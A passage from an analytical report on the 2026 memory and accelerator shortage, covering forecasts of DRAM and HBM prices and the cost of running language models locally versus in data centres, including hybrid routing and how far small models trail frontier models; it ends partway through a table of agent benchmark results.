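In 2026 memory seems to be the tighter of the two. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), an August forecast from a Taiwanese market research firm, projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% to 68%. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026. In 2027 they would spend $202 on memory and $95 on everything else. Memory would therefore absorb the entire increase in 2027, and much of that would pay for higher prices rather than more bytes. TrendForce has since lowered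 its outlook for memory prices, so the real share may be smaller.

Chip designers are also using HBM more sparingly. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* on an earnings call by SK hynix, the South Korean company that supplies Nvidia with HBM. Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight. SK hynix said these customers want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM.

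HBM is a form of DRAM, the memory in every phone and computer, and the same manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same silicon wafers. HBM needs more wafer for each byte, partly because vertical connections take up space on its chips. In 2024 Micron, the largest American memory maker, put the ratio at about three to one, so a factory makes about three gigabytes less ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it produces. At that ratio, the 288 GB in one of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators uses as much wafer as the memory of 72 iPhones with 12 GB each.

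SK hynix told analysts that more investment and more factories do not increase memory supply proportionally, because HBM's share of production is growing and finer manufacturing processes bring smaller gains than they used to.

Data centres also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers, so HBM isn't the only competitor for the wafers. HBM may no longer be the most profitable product, either. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price forecast for HBM4, the current generation, of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Ordinary memory sells for about $21 per gigabyte in American shops. Even if the manufacturer got only half of that, a wafer of ordinary memory would bring in about as much as a wafer of HBM4. Manufacturers may therefore shift wafers to HBM more slowly, but phone makers would still have to outbid the buyers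 of server memory.

The memory shortage also casts doubt on Epoch AI's supply forecast, which extends to 2032. IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term contracts already take up about half of the available memory capacity. If data centres had all of that half and took the other half within a year, while total output grew by 25%, they would get 2.5 times as much memory as before. That is less than 3.4 times, and they could take the other half only once. Capacity to serve tokens can keep more than tripling for a few years only if each new gigabyte can serve far more tokens than the last, for example because it is faster.

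### What the shortage does to people's devices

*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average American price of a 32 GB desktop memory kit at about $675 in late November, and still rising. The figure of $21 per gigabyte comes from this price. At this rate, a 27-billion-parameter model in a usual 4-bit format, which takes up 15 GB including scaling factors, needs about $320 of memory. At 16 bits, the same model needs 54 GB, which would cost about $1,140, so quantisation saves its owner about $820. Laptops and phones use other kinds of DRAM, whose prices differ, but the same factories make those too.

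TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) attributes the shortage of graphics cards mainly to AI infrastructure straining the supply of the fast memory they contain. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported in November that card prices had soared. The RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, is one of the best consumer cards for local models. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* cites a laptop maker that sees "massive price increases and extremely limited supply".

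Manufacturers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest fall on record, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by IDC, a market research firm. IDC updated its forecast on December 2. The figures in the table come from Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and from 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a more detailed Chinese news report. The prices for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

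| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Cheap phones shipped | 533 million | – | about 180 million |

The average price rises by half in two years, partly because cheap models disappear from the average. IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) reports that Counterpoint, a rival firm, forecasts a 6% drop in shipments in 2027, compared with IDC's 12.6%.

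The fall in phone shipments probably matters less to local AI than it seems, since most of the lost shipments are cheap phones that could hold only a very small language model. IDC expects Apple's phone shipments to fall by just 2.8% in 2027. Counterpoint reports that manufacturers are also putting less memory into the phones they still make, which is a bigger problem for local AI. IDC expects "Less on-device AI" and says the shortage is pushing AI work back to the cloud.

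The one exception is flash memory, which stores files and is heading for a glut, according to a TrendForce release in TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. Larger drives could hold experts that don't fit in a device's memory, but TrendForce expects phone and PC brands to cut storage as well to save money.

The data-centre boom has so far strengthened the case for efficient models by making each gigabyte they save worth more, but it has weakened the case for running models locally by raising the price of the machine a user needs.

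### Forecasts, and who makes them

TechPowerUp's *DRAM Prices May Level Off in Late 2027 Before Dropping in 2028* presents several forecasts together. Each forecaster's business is some reason to be cautious about its forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast for DRAM | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Price rises shrink during 2027 and stop in its second half; prices fall in 2028 | Sells research on the memory market |
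| Micron's chief executive | Shortage worse in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | Sells memory at record margins |
| SK hynix | Shortage lasts until 2030 | Sells memory; its share price has halved since mid-year |
| Dell's chief executive | Shortage worse in 2027 | Buys memory, but gains if customers order computers early |
| Acer's chief executive | Memory makers may be overstating the shortage | Buys memory and wants it cheaper |

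Micron has a financial interest in predicting a memory shortage. Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026) reports that the company expects to keep 86.25% of its quarterly revenue after production costs. Micron also wants customers to commit years ahead, and fear of a shortage makes them more likely to do so. *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026) reported in June that the company had secured $100 billion of such deals.

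SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter. But its shares were down just over half from their peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Those investors would welcome a prediction that scarcity will last until 2030.

The manufacturers may still be right, and their signed orders are better evidence than anybody else has. SK hynix has contracts with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits, which makes it costly to walk away. SK hynix also says it is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating.

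Unsigned orders are weaker evidence. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that Micron's customers receive about 50% of the DRAM they request. A buyer who expects to get half of an order has a good reason to ask for double, so the true gap could be considerably smaller than these figures suggest.

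TrendForce and the manufacturers both expect supply to stay tight throughout 2027, so their forecasts differ mainly about 2028. TrendForce's quarterly estimates, listed by EconoTimes, imply that memory prices will be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. "Levelling off" therefore means that prices stop rising at a level even higher than today's. TrendForce's outlook changed noticeably between August and November, so its record gives no strong reason to trust it over the manufacturers, but it has less to gain from predicting either outcome.

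### Two ways out of scarcity

Factories could catch up with demand. Micron expects its shipments to grow by 20% to 25% in each of the next two years. Even if demand stopped growing today, supply growing at 25% a year would take just over three years to catch up if customers really want twice the current supply, or 14 months if they want only 30% more. The first case is close to SK hynix's forecast and the second to TrendForce's. The timing therefore depends heavily on how many of the orders are real.

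New memory factories won't help much before 2028, and IDC expects no relief for phone makers before then. SK hynix plans to open the first plant at a new site in Yongin in 2027, but will then have to raise its output. Micron will start moving equipment into its new factory in Hiroshima only in the second half of 2028. Still, the memory industry has a long history of building too much in good years, and both Micron and SK hynix lost billions of dollars as recently as 2023.

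Demand could also fall, or its funding could run out. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), a Chinese report on TrendForce's forecast, lists three risks: American policy could slow the building of data centres, Nvidia could lend less to the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips, and international tensions could restrict where advanced chips go. Chinese cloud companies have already cut some of their memory orders for 2027, but North American cloud companies quickly bought that supply. According to Ganglani, the Bank of Korea estimates that South Korean exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by up to $100 billion if the American technology companies reduce their spending.

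The best-known precedent is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, much as efficiency gains now let each chip serve more tokens. Most of the fibre lay unused, and the price of sending data collapsed. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

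The comparison has limits. Much of the fibre never carried any traffic, whereas AI companies today are short of chips. Fibre also lasts for decades and costs little to leave in the ground, while accelerators lose most of their value within several years, so a glut of them would be shorter. But the precedent still shows how a surplus can reach households, which bought cheaper service from whoever had taken over the networks rather than owning the fibre themselves.

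### Who would own the surplus

Surplus accelerators would belong to the cloud companies, or to their lenders if some of those companies failed. The highest bidders would probably be other data-centre operators, who have the buildings and power to run them and enough customers to fill large batches.

Few of the newest chips would be useful in a home. A GB200 rack holds 13.4 TB of memory and reads it at 576 TB per second, but it needs liquid cooling and draws around 120 kilowatts, as much as a hundred average American homes. Its GPUs sit on boards made for that rack. Older chips are easier to reuse. Most H100s are in servers with eight GPUs that draw about 10 kilowatts, which is too much for a living room but manageable in a company's server room. Such a server has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. Nvidia also sold the H100 as a card that fits into a workstation, although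 it relies on a server's fans for cooling. A glut would help firms that want to run large open-weight models themselves much more than it would help people with laptops.

A memory maker that loses HBM orders can use the wafers for phone and laptop memory instead, although HBM already built into accelerators can't be moved to phones. If data centres slump, ordinary users would probably benefit mainly through new devices that have more memory for the same price. This would take time, because manufacturers also cut production when prices fall.

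### Signs that scarcity is ending

The clearest early sign that the shortage is nearly over would be a cancelled order that no other buyer takes. When Chinese companies gave up memory in the autumn of 2026, it sold at once. Customers forfeiting their deposits to escape long-term contracts would also show that the shortage is nearly over. After either sign, the contract price of DRAM should fall within a quarter or two.

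The hourly rent of an H100 is a good measure of how abundant accelerators are. The chip's own electricity costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a glut, an owner with idle chips would accept any rent that covers this and the other costs of running them, however much the chips cost to buy. AI companies would also no longer have a reason to limit customers' usage at peak hours.

Cloud companies' capital spending would help to show why an accelerator shortage had ended. If prices fall while these companies keep increasing their spending and processing more tokens, production has caught up with demand. If prices fall because spending has dropped, the surplus may be brief, since manufacturers would postpone building more factories.

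Accelerators could become abundant in data centres well before they do in homes. The best indicator for local models is the amount of memory in a mid-range phone or laptop, which manufacturers are currently reducing.

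## Whether abundant accelerators would move AI onto personal devices

Data centres can buy cheap accelerators too, and they get more work out of each chip than a personal device does by batching requests and keeping the chip busy around the clock. Abundant accelerators may therefore lower the price of hosted models, which companies run for their customers, without giving people a reason to run models themselves.

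### A thirtyfold gap or a 1.4-fold gap

Goedecke's estimate that local inference takes about 30 times the resources combines differences in hardware and batching. He compares the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, with Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU that gets about three times the arithmetic and just under four times the memory bandwidth from the same power. He doesn't say how much of the estimate comes from batching, but if the hardware accounts for a factor of 3.5, batching must account for a factor of about 8.6.

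The hardware figures agree with Nvidia's ratings, by which the B200 reads 8 GB per second from memory for each watt and the RTX 4090 reads 2.2. A laptop does much better than a gaming GPU. The M5 Max reads 6.4 GB per second per watt even if it draws all 96 watts its adapter supplies, so the B200 is only 1.25 times as efficient. Goedecke's allowance for batching looks reasonable, perhaps a little low. An H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could write about 13 times as many tokens per second for 24 people at once as for one person, if each has a text of 4,000 tokens. At the same power, each token would take a thirteenth of the energy. Replacing Goedecke's 8.6 with 13 gives a gap of about 47 times for the gaming GPU and 16 times for the laptop, so 30 is about right.

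Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on the B200 and Apple's M4 Max and found that the B200 led by a factor of only about 1.4 in accuracy per watt. To compare the hardware itself, they gave each chip one request at a time, which removes the data centre's main advantage, batching requests from many users. Accuracy per watt also ignores time. A chip that draws half the power but takes three times as long to produce the same answers scores twice as well, even though it uses 50% more energy. In accuracy per joule, the B200 led the M4 Max by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, and a data-centre chip from SambaNova led it by 6.5 to 7.4. If batching multiplies the B200's lead per joule by 13, the gap becomes 21 to 30, close to Goedecke's estimate. Batching therefore explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

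The 1.4 ratio is also less reliable than it looks. A model should be equally accurate on both machines, so accuracy per watt should differ only because average power differs. Dividing the published success rates by the scores gives about 353 watts for the Mac and 253 for the B200, and these figures barely change between models of 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Measured power would normally vary more, and 353 watts is far too much for this Mac. The scores also imply that the B200 finished its answers only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the Mac, although it has nearly fifteen times the memory bandwidth. The Mac probably used less energy than the study suggests, and a well-tuned B200 would have too.

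*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) found that a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, drawing 140 watts, used 3.7 to 6.4 times as much energy per question as closed models in the cloud. The Mac and the cloud ran different models, and the cloud figure is an estimate from the literature of 2 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens written, or 7.2 joules per token. Newer hardware may need far less. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can produce 400,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model, which works out to 0.3 joules per token at 120 kilowatts. If such racks run fully loaded, the Mac's disadvantage could be more than 20 times larger than the study found.

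A comparison without batching can favour the local machine. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives speeds of 10 to 11 tokens per second for an M4 Max running a 70-billion-parameter model and about 90 for an H100, which costs twenty times as much. For one user, the Mac produces over twice as many tokens per dollar. But when the H100 batches requests from 24 people with 4,000 tokens of context each, it reads 38 GB of weights and about 31 GB of cache per step, so it can produce at most roughly 1,160 tokens per second in total, or 48 per person. At that rate, it produces 110 times as many tokens per second as the Mac and more than five times as many per dollar.

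### What a million tokens costs

The DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI, is a good test case because it can hold gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that many companies also host. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) gives the price of the 128 GB version as $6,995 in October, up from $3,999 at launch. In Nvidia's tests with gpt-oss-120b, the Spark processed prompts at 1,725 tokens per second and generated answers at 55.4 tokens per second.

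Suppose the owner keeps the computer for three years and it draws 200 watts while working. Electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the rate in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025). If prompts are three times as long as answers, the computer reads three million tokens for every million it writes. The writing takes 5.0 hours and the reading takes 0.5, so the electricity costs about 16 cents.

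Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that in August 2025, the hosted price of gpt-oss-120b was $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. At those prices, the same work cost $1.05. Hosted prices may have changed since, but they would have to rise a lot to alter the result.

| Hours of work per day | Tokens written in three years | Local cost per million written | Hosted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
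| 1 | 0.2 billion | $35.28 | $1.05 |
| 4 | 0.8 billion | $8.94 | $1.05 |
| 8 | 1.6 billion | $4.55 | $1.05 |
| 24 | 4.8 billion | $1.63 | $1.05 |

With one request at a time, the DGX Spark does not break even within three years, even if it runs nonstop. It saves about 89 cents per million tokens, so it would need to process 7.9 billion tokens to pay for itself, which would take five years of nonstop use. At the launch price, it would have broken even in three years if used just under 23 hours a day. To break even in three years at eight hours a day, it would have to cost about $1,400. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* reports lower speeds with different software, 1,169 tokens per second for reading and 41 for writing, which would raise the cost of nonstop use to $2.21 per million tokens.

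Running several agents at once helps, but the gain is limited. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of a dense 27-billion-parameter model on small computers. The fastest for a single user, a $3,999.99 Corsair machine, generated 19.8 tokens per second. An ASUS machine handling eight requests generated 40.0 tokens per second in total, or 5 for each request. If eight agents doubled the DGX Spark's total generation speed, it would have to run about 20 hours a day to break even.

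Cheaper accelerators favor local inference only if the price of personal devices falls faster than the price of hosted models. If the DGX Spark and the hosted price both fell by half while the price of electricity stayed the same, running a million tokens locally would save only 36 cents, and the owner would need six years of nonstop use to break even instead of five.

Owning hardware can save money when a group shares it. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a $2,000 RTX 5090 takes about 24 years to break even at a million tokens a day. A small team using 30 million a day would break even in about 292 days, though the card now costs much more. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs runs the same models at between half and a twenty-sixth of the price of a hosted service. This supports companies owning their servers,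 which batch requests just as a cloud company's do.

Whether a local device saves money also depends on which hosted model it replaces. A $200 monthly subscription to a closed model costs $7,200 over three years, slightly more than the DGX Spark. Someone who could replace that subscription with gpt-oss-120b on the Spark would roughly break even, but could save far more by paying for hosted gpt-oss-120b. *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes processing millions of tokens a day on two mini PCs to avoid such fees. At the 2025 price and in the mix above, four million tokens of hosted gpt-oss-120b would cost about a dollar.

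### When the device was bought anyway

For someone who already owns a suitable computer, the only extra cost is electricity, so the same million tokens cost 16 cents instead of $1.05. For most people the saving is tiny. Someone who gets twenty 300-token answers a day uses 180,000 tokens a month and saves about 16 cents.

Automated work can save more. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) uses a small local model, phi4-mini, to classify sensor readings. At 100,000 readings a day, the model uses about 6 cents of electricity, while the cheapest cloud model in the comparison costs $8.60. The local model classified 97.4% of indoor readings and 92.9% of outdoor readings correctly. The task suits a local device because each prompt has a few hundred tokens and the answer has only one, so the device generates very little text. However, the comparison excludes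 the cost of local hardware, and the hosted models are different from the local one.

Most owners fall in between, because they would buy a computer anyway but have to pay extra for enough memory. Dell sells a version of the DGX Spark with 64 GB for $4,999. Voltgrid News reports that models can use 58.8 GB of that, slightly too little for the 63 GB file of gpt-oss-120b. A buyer who pays about $2,000 more for 128 GB just to run this model would have to use it for 11 hours a day to recover the difference.

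If memory were cheap enough that ordinary laptops came with 64 or 128 GB, many people could run fairly large models without paying extra for hardware. The price of hosted models would hardly matter to them, since both options would cost almost nothing.

### Reasons that don't rest on cost

Privacy is probably the strongest reason to run a model locally. Ackerman (2026) writes in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that the real selling point for many buyers is that their data stays on their own machine and doesn't train future models. This protection covers only what the model does on the device. An agent that searches the web still sends its search terms over the internet, and a thief or hacker can still get at the data on a laptop. A company can also keep its data private by running a model on its own server.

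People overestimate how often local models answer faster than hosted ones. Suppose the round trip to a data centre takes a tenth of a second, the hosted model writes 150 tokens per second and the local one writes 50. The hosted answer would overtake the local one after about eight tokens. A local model finishes first if it is small enough to write quickly or if the answer is only a few words long. Goedecke expects voice assistants to use a small, fast model for the conversation and pass difficult questions to a large one.

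Agents don't need quick answers when nobody is waiting for their results. Stratechery argues that such agents will become the largest market for inference and that data centres could serve them with slower, cheaper memory and older chips. If so, hosted inference for these agents would be slower but cheaper.

A local model also works without a connection, which matters on ships, in some factories and during outages. The owner can keep using the same version for years, and no provider can cut quotas or raise prices. Goedecke mentions steering, which means changing the numbers inside a running model to influence its behaviour. Hosted services rarely allow this. He grants that some people will accept a weaker and more expensive model for such reasons, but he expects them to remain a niche.

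Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, make a case based on national interest. They define a country's capacity as follows:

gross domestic intelligence = intelligence per watt × the smaller of (power available for AI) and (power its chips can use)

In their view, China has enough electricity but too few good chips, while the United States has the chips but can't connect new data centres to the grid fast enough. Laptops can use the grid connections that homes and offices already have. They estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators, and that using these would add 30% to 40% to the country's inference capacity.

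The argument is right about the grid, since laptops don't require new substations. But the estimate counts devices that may have too little memory. Ackerman notes that most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB, and the operating system and other programs need some of that, so many of them could run only models with a few billion parameters.

Running open-weight models on personal devices would protect other countries from losing access to an American service, but running them in a domestic data centre would do the same at a lower cost per token. These countries would still depend on foreign chips. Dunnmon and colleagues hope that local AI will spread American chips and models abroad, which would do little to make the buyers more independent.

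### What people can buy in late 2026

Several manufacturers now build computers for local models, usually with up to 128 GB of memory that the processor and GPU share. These include the DGX Spark and desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip. In June, Tech Times' *Local AI Inference Mini PC Now Runs 235B Models* (2026) gave a starting price of $3,999 for AMD's own machine and under $1,800 for the GMKtec EVO-X2, which uses the same chip.

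Laptops with Nvidia's new N1X chip, sold as RTX Spark, came out on October 16 (Chiappetta, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*). They have up to 128 GB of memory, and the best versions cost up to $6,000. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* found that laptop impressive for local AI but weaker at games.

The software has improved too. Ackerman credits agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes with making local models useful. These programs let a model operate the computer instead of only chatting. Nvidia's PAIR software combines the processing power of several computers on a home or office network.

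Most people are more likely to encounter a local model that somebody else has installed than to install one themselves. Google builds a small model, Gemini Nano, into its Chrome browser. In *Using Local (AI) Compute To Reduce Reliance On Frontier Models*, Green (2026) tested Gemini Nano on search-engine marketing and found that it could handle some tasks but not others. Apple has included a model of about 3 billion parameters in its recent phones since 2024.

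A more radical design wires the model into the chip. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip in February 2026 with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, and reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, which is what usually limits speed for a single user. But an owner who wants a new model has to buy a new chip, which is a serious problem while small models improve every few months.

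Sales figures are easier to find than usage figures. Dunnmon and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of the PCs shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2024 could run AI locally, but also write that the accelerators in people's devices sit idle most of the day. Owning such a PC is therefore poor evidence that someone runs language models on it.

### Dividing the work between device and data centre

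In a hybrid system, a program called a router sends each query to either a local model or a hosted one, depending on whether it judges that the local model can answer it. Dunnmon and colleagues advocate hybrid systems as the best design, rather than as a step towards fully local AI. They accept that data-centre chips run any given model more efficiently than local chips do, but they expect most queries to need only a small model.

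Their evidence comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study, which simulated a day of traffic with 80.2 million queries. The router could send each query to one of four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, running on M4 Max computers, or to Qwen3-235B, running on Nvidia H200 GPUs. The table compares the results with sending every query to Qwen3-235B.

| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
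|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

Every misjudged query goes to Qwen3-235B, so the savings are proportional to the router's accuracy, and an error never produces a worse answer. A real router would sometimes leave a hard question with a small model, and the user would get a wrong answer.

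The energy figures also overstate the benefit of local inference. A perfect router moves 80.7% of queries to local models and saves 80.4% of the energy. Unless hard queries take less energy than easy ones, the study must be treating local answers as using almost no energy. It also measured energy while serving one request at a time, whereas a real data centre would batch requests.

Suppose that a local answer takes a tenth of the energy the large model needs when it handles one request at a time. Perfect routing then saves 73% of the energy. But if batching cuts the data centre's energy per answer by an assumed factor of 13, the hybrid uses 24% more energy than sending everything to the large model. Running the small models in the data centre with the same batching restores the 73% saving.

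The cost figures use hosted prices for all the models, including the small ones, and leave out the price of the user's computer. They therefore measure what a company would save by routing queries among hosted models of different sizes. Routing is clearly worthwhile, but most of its benefit doesn't depend on where the small models run.

AI providers may still prefer to put the small models on users' devices. They would then no longer pay to answer the easy queries, because users have already bought the devices and pay for the electricity. That gives providers a reason to choose the hybrid even when it uses more energy in total. Dunnmon and colleagues want governments to strengthen this incentive with tax breaks for providers that move inference to users' devices, and with public procurement rules that favour local inference where possible.

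## Whether small models will be good enough

As small models improve, a hybrid system can keep more queries on the device. The number depends on how far small models trail frontier models, and on whether a task has a quality level beyond which a stronger model makes no difference to the user.

### Months behind or years behind

The gap between open-weight and closed models is much smaller than the gap between models that run on consumer hardware and frontier models, because many open-weight models are far too large for a personal device.

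Epoch AI tracks the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. The lag looks slightly longer in individual scores. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 when it came out in January, below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was nearly six months old. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so the difference may not mean much. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and takes up over 500 GB at 4 bits, so its lag is weak evidence about local use.

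Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on a single consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On all four measures in its data, the best such model scored below a frontier model that was six to eight months old. More recent Capabilities Index scores suggest a similar or slightly longer lag. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, which needs about 19 GB at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. It also scored almost 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month.

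Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks consumer hardware is years behind the frontier. The disagreement is probably partly about which hardware counts. Few people own an RTX 5090, and phones are much further behind. Google's phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B, from April 2026, scores 43.4 on GPQA Diamond and 60.0 on MMLU-Pro. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3 Opus scored 47 and 70 more than two years earlier, in February 2024.

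The lag also depends on the ability in question. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the tests suggest. On obscure facts, Li's study found almost no improvement among models of the same size, so that lag may not be shrinking at all. For somebody with a good GPU who asks questions like those in the tests, the lag is under a year or not much more. But Brundage is probably right about phone users and anyone who relies on a model's memory for rare facts.

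### The best model for a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* considers open-weight models that fit on a 128 GB MacBook Pro and generate at least 5 tokens per second. For each of five dates, it names the one with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Date | Model | Bits per weight | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 4 | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 4 | 16 |
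| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | about 4 | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 2 for most weights | 47 |

The drop in March 2025 can't be right, since Qwen2.5 72B was still available. The row also leaves out QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model that Alibaba released that month. On an older version of the same index, QwQ-32B scored 48 in Epoch AI's data, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5 32B and 49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which came out five months later. Much of the jump from 14 to 33, which the article credits to mixture-of-experts models, probably came from training models to reason, since QwQ-32B isn't a mixture-of-experts model. The improvement also came earlier than the table suggests.

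The last score is for the full version of V4 Flash, not the 2-bit copy that fits on the laptop, so Qwen3.6 27B's score of 46 is a safer figure for May 2026. The best score possible on the laptop has probably risen since, because DeepSeek's July update of V4 Flash is stronger and needs no more memory. September's V4.1-Flash doesn't fit, because it would need around 160 GB even at 2 bits.

The article's doubling time of 10.7 months can't hold for much longer. At that rate, the score would reach 102 in May 2027, but the index is an average of test scores and can't go above 100. (The article itself expects about 75.)

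### A million single questions

To study how much ordinary use such models could handle, Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected about a million single-turn queries (one question and one answer). Half were real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat, and nearly all the others were reasoning questions from NaturalReasoning. The set also included 38,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects.

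For the chat prompts, a language model compared each answer with Qwen3-235B's, and a win or a tie counted as a success. Answers to the other questions had to agree with a reference answer.

| Queries | Best single local model | Any of 20-odd local models | Any of three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (500,000) | 88.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| NaturalReasoning (500,000) | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
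| MMLU-Pro (12,000) | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA (26,500) | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, had an overall success rate of 71.3%. That figure seems to be a plain average of the four sets, which gives SuperGPQA as much weight as WildChat. If every query counts equally, the rate is about 76%.

The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 88.7%, by counting a query as answered if any of the 20-odd local models got it right. This standard is very generous, particularly for multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with only 27% for three models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection explains how local models can beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 combined. To match that result, a home user would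 have to run every model and then know which answer to trust.

The study's figures for NaturalReasoning are also inconsistent. An appendix puts the share of questions that at least one local model could solve at 63.0%, not 88.3%. That is lower than the 64.9% for the best single model, which is impossible if both figures cover the same models and questions. The 80.7% the study uses in its routing simulation is exactly halfway between 63.0% and the appendix's 98.4% for WildChat, so the simulation may be based on the lower figure.

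The chat result depends on the model chosen for comparison. Because ties count as successes, a model as good as Qwen3-235B would succeed more than half the time. Still, gpt-oss-120b's rate of 88.9% is good evidence that it writes chat answers at least as well as Qwen3-235B. But Qwen3-235B is well behind the frontier. Its reasoning version from July 2025 scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points below GPT-5.5. That gap won't matter for many chat prompts, such as requests for a polite email or a recipe, because the answers have limited room for improvement.

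The study's limit of 20 billion active parameters includes gpt-oss-120b but excludes Qwen3-32B, a dense model that far more people could run because it takes up less than 20 GB at 4 bits. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 69.5% of queries, nearly as many as gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 57.5% and Qwen3-4B on about 49%. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B succeeded on 38.0% of a smaller sample and took an average of 37 seconds per query.

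In 2025, a well-equipped laptop could handle roughly three quarters of such queries and a phone about two fifths. Both shares should be higher now, because Qwen3.6 27B scores 13 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on the laptop index.

### Long agent tasks

Models succeed much less often on tasks that take many steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran several models as agents on 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and on the 165 research and office tasks in GAIA, which require tools. The local machine was a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, and the data-centre machine had eight H100s.

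| Test and model | Mac | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, gpt-oss-120b | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Kimi-K2.5 | – | 29.1% |
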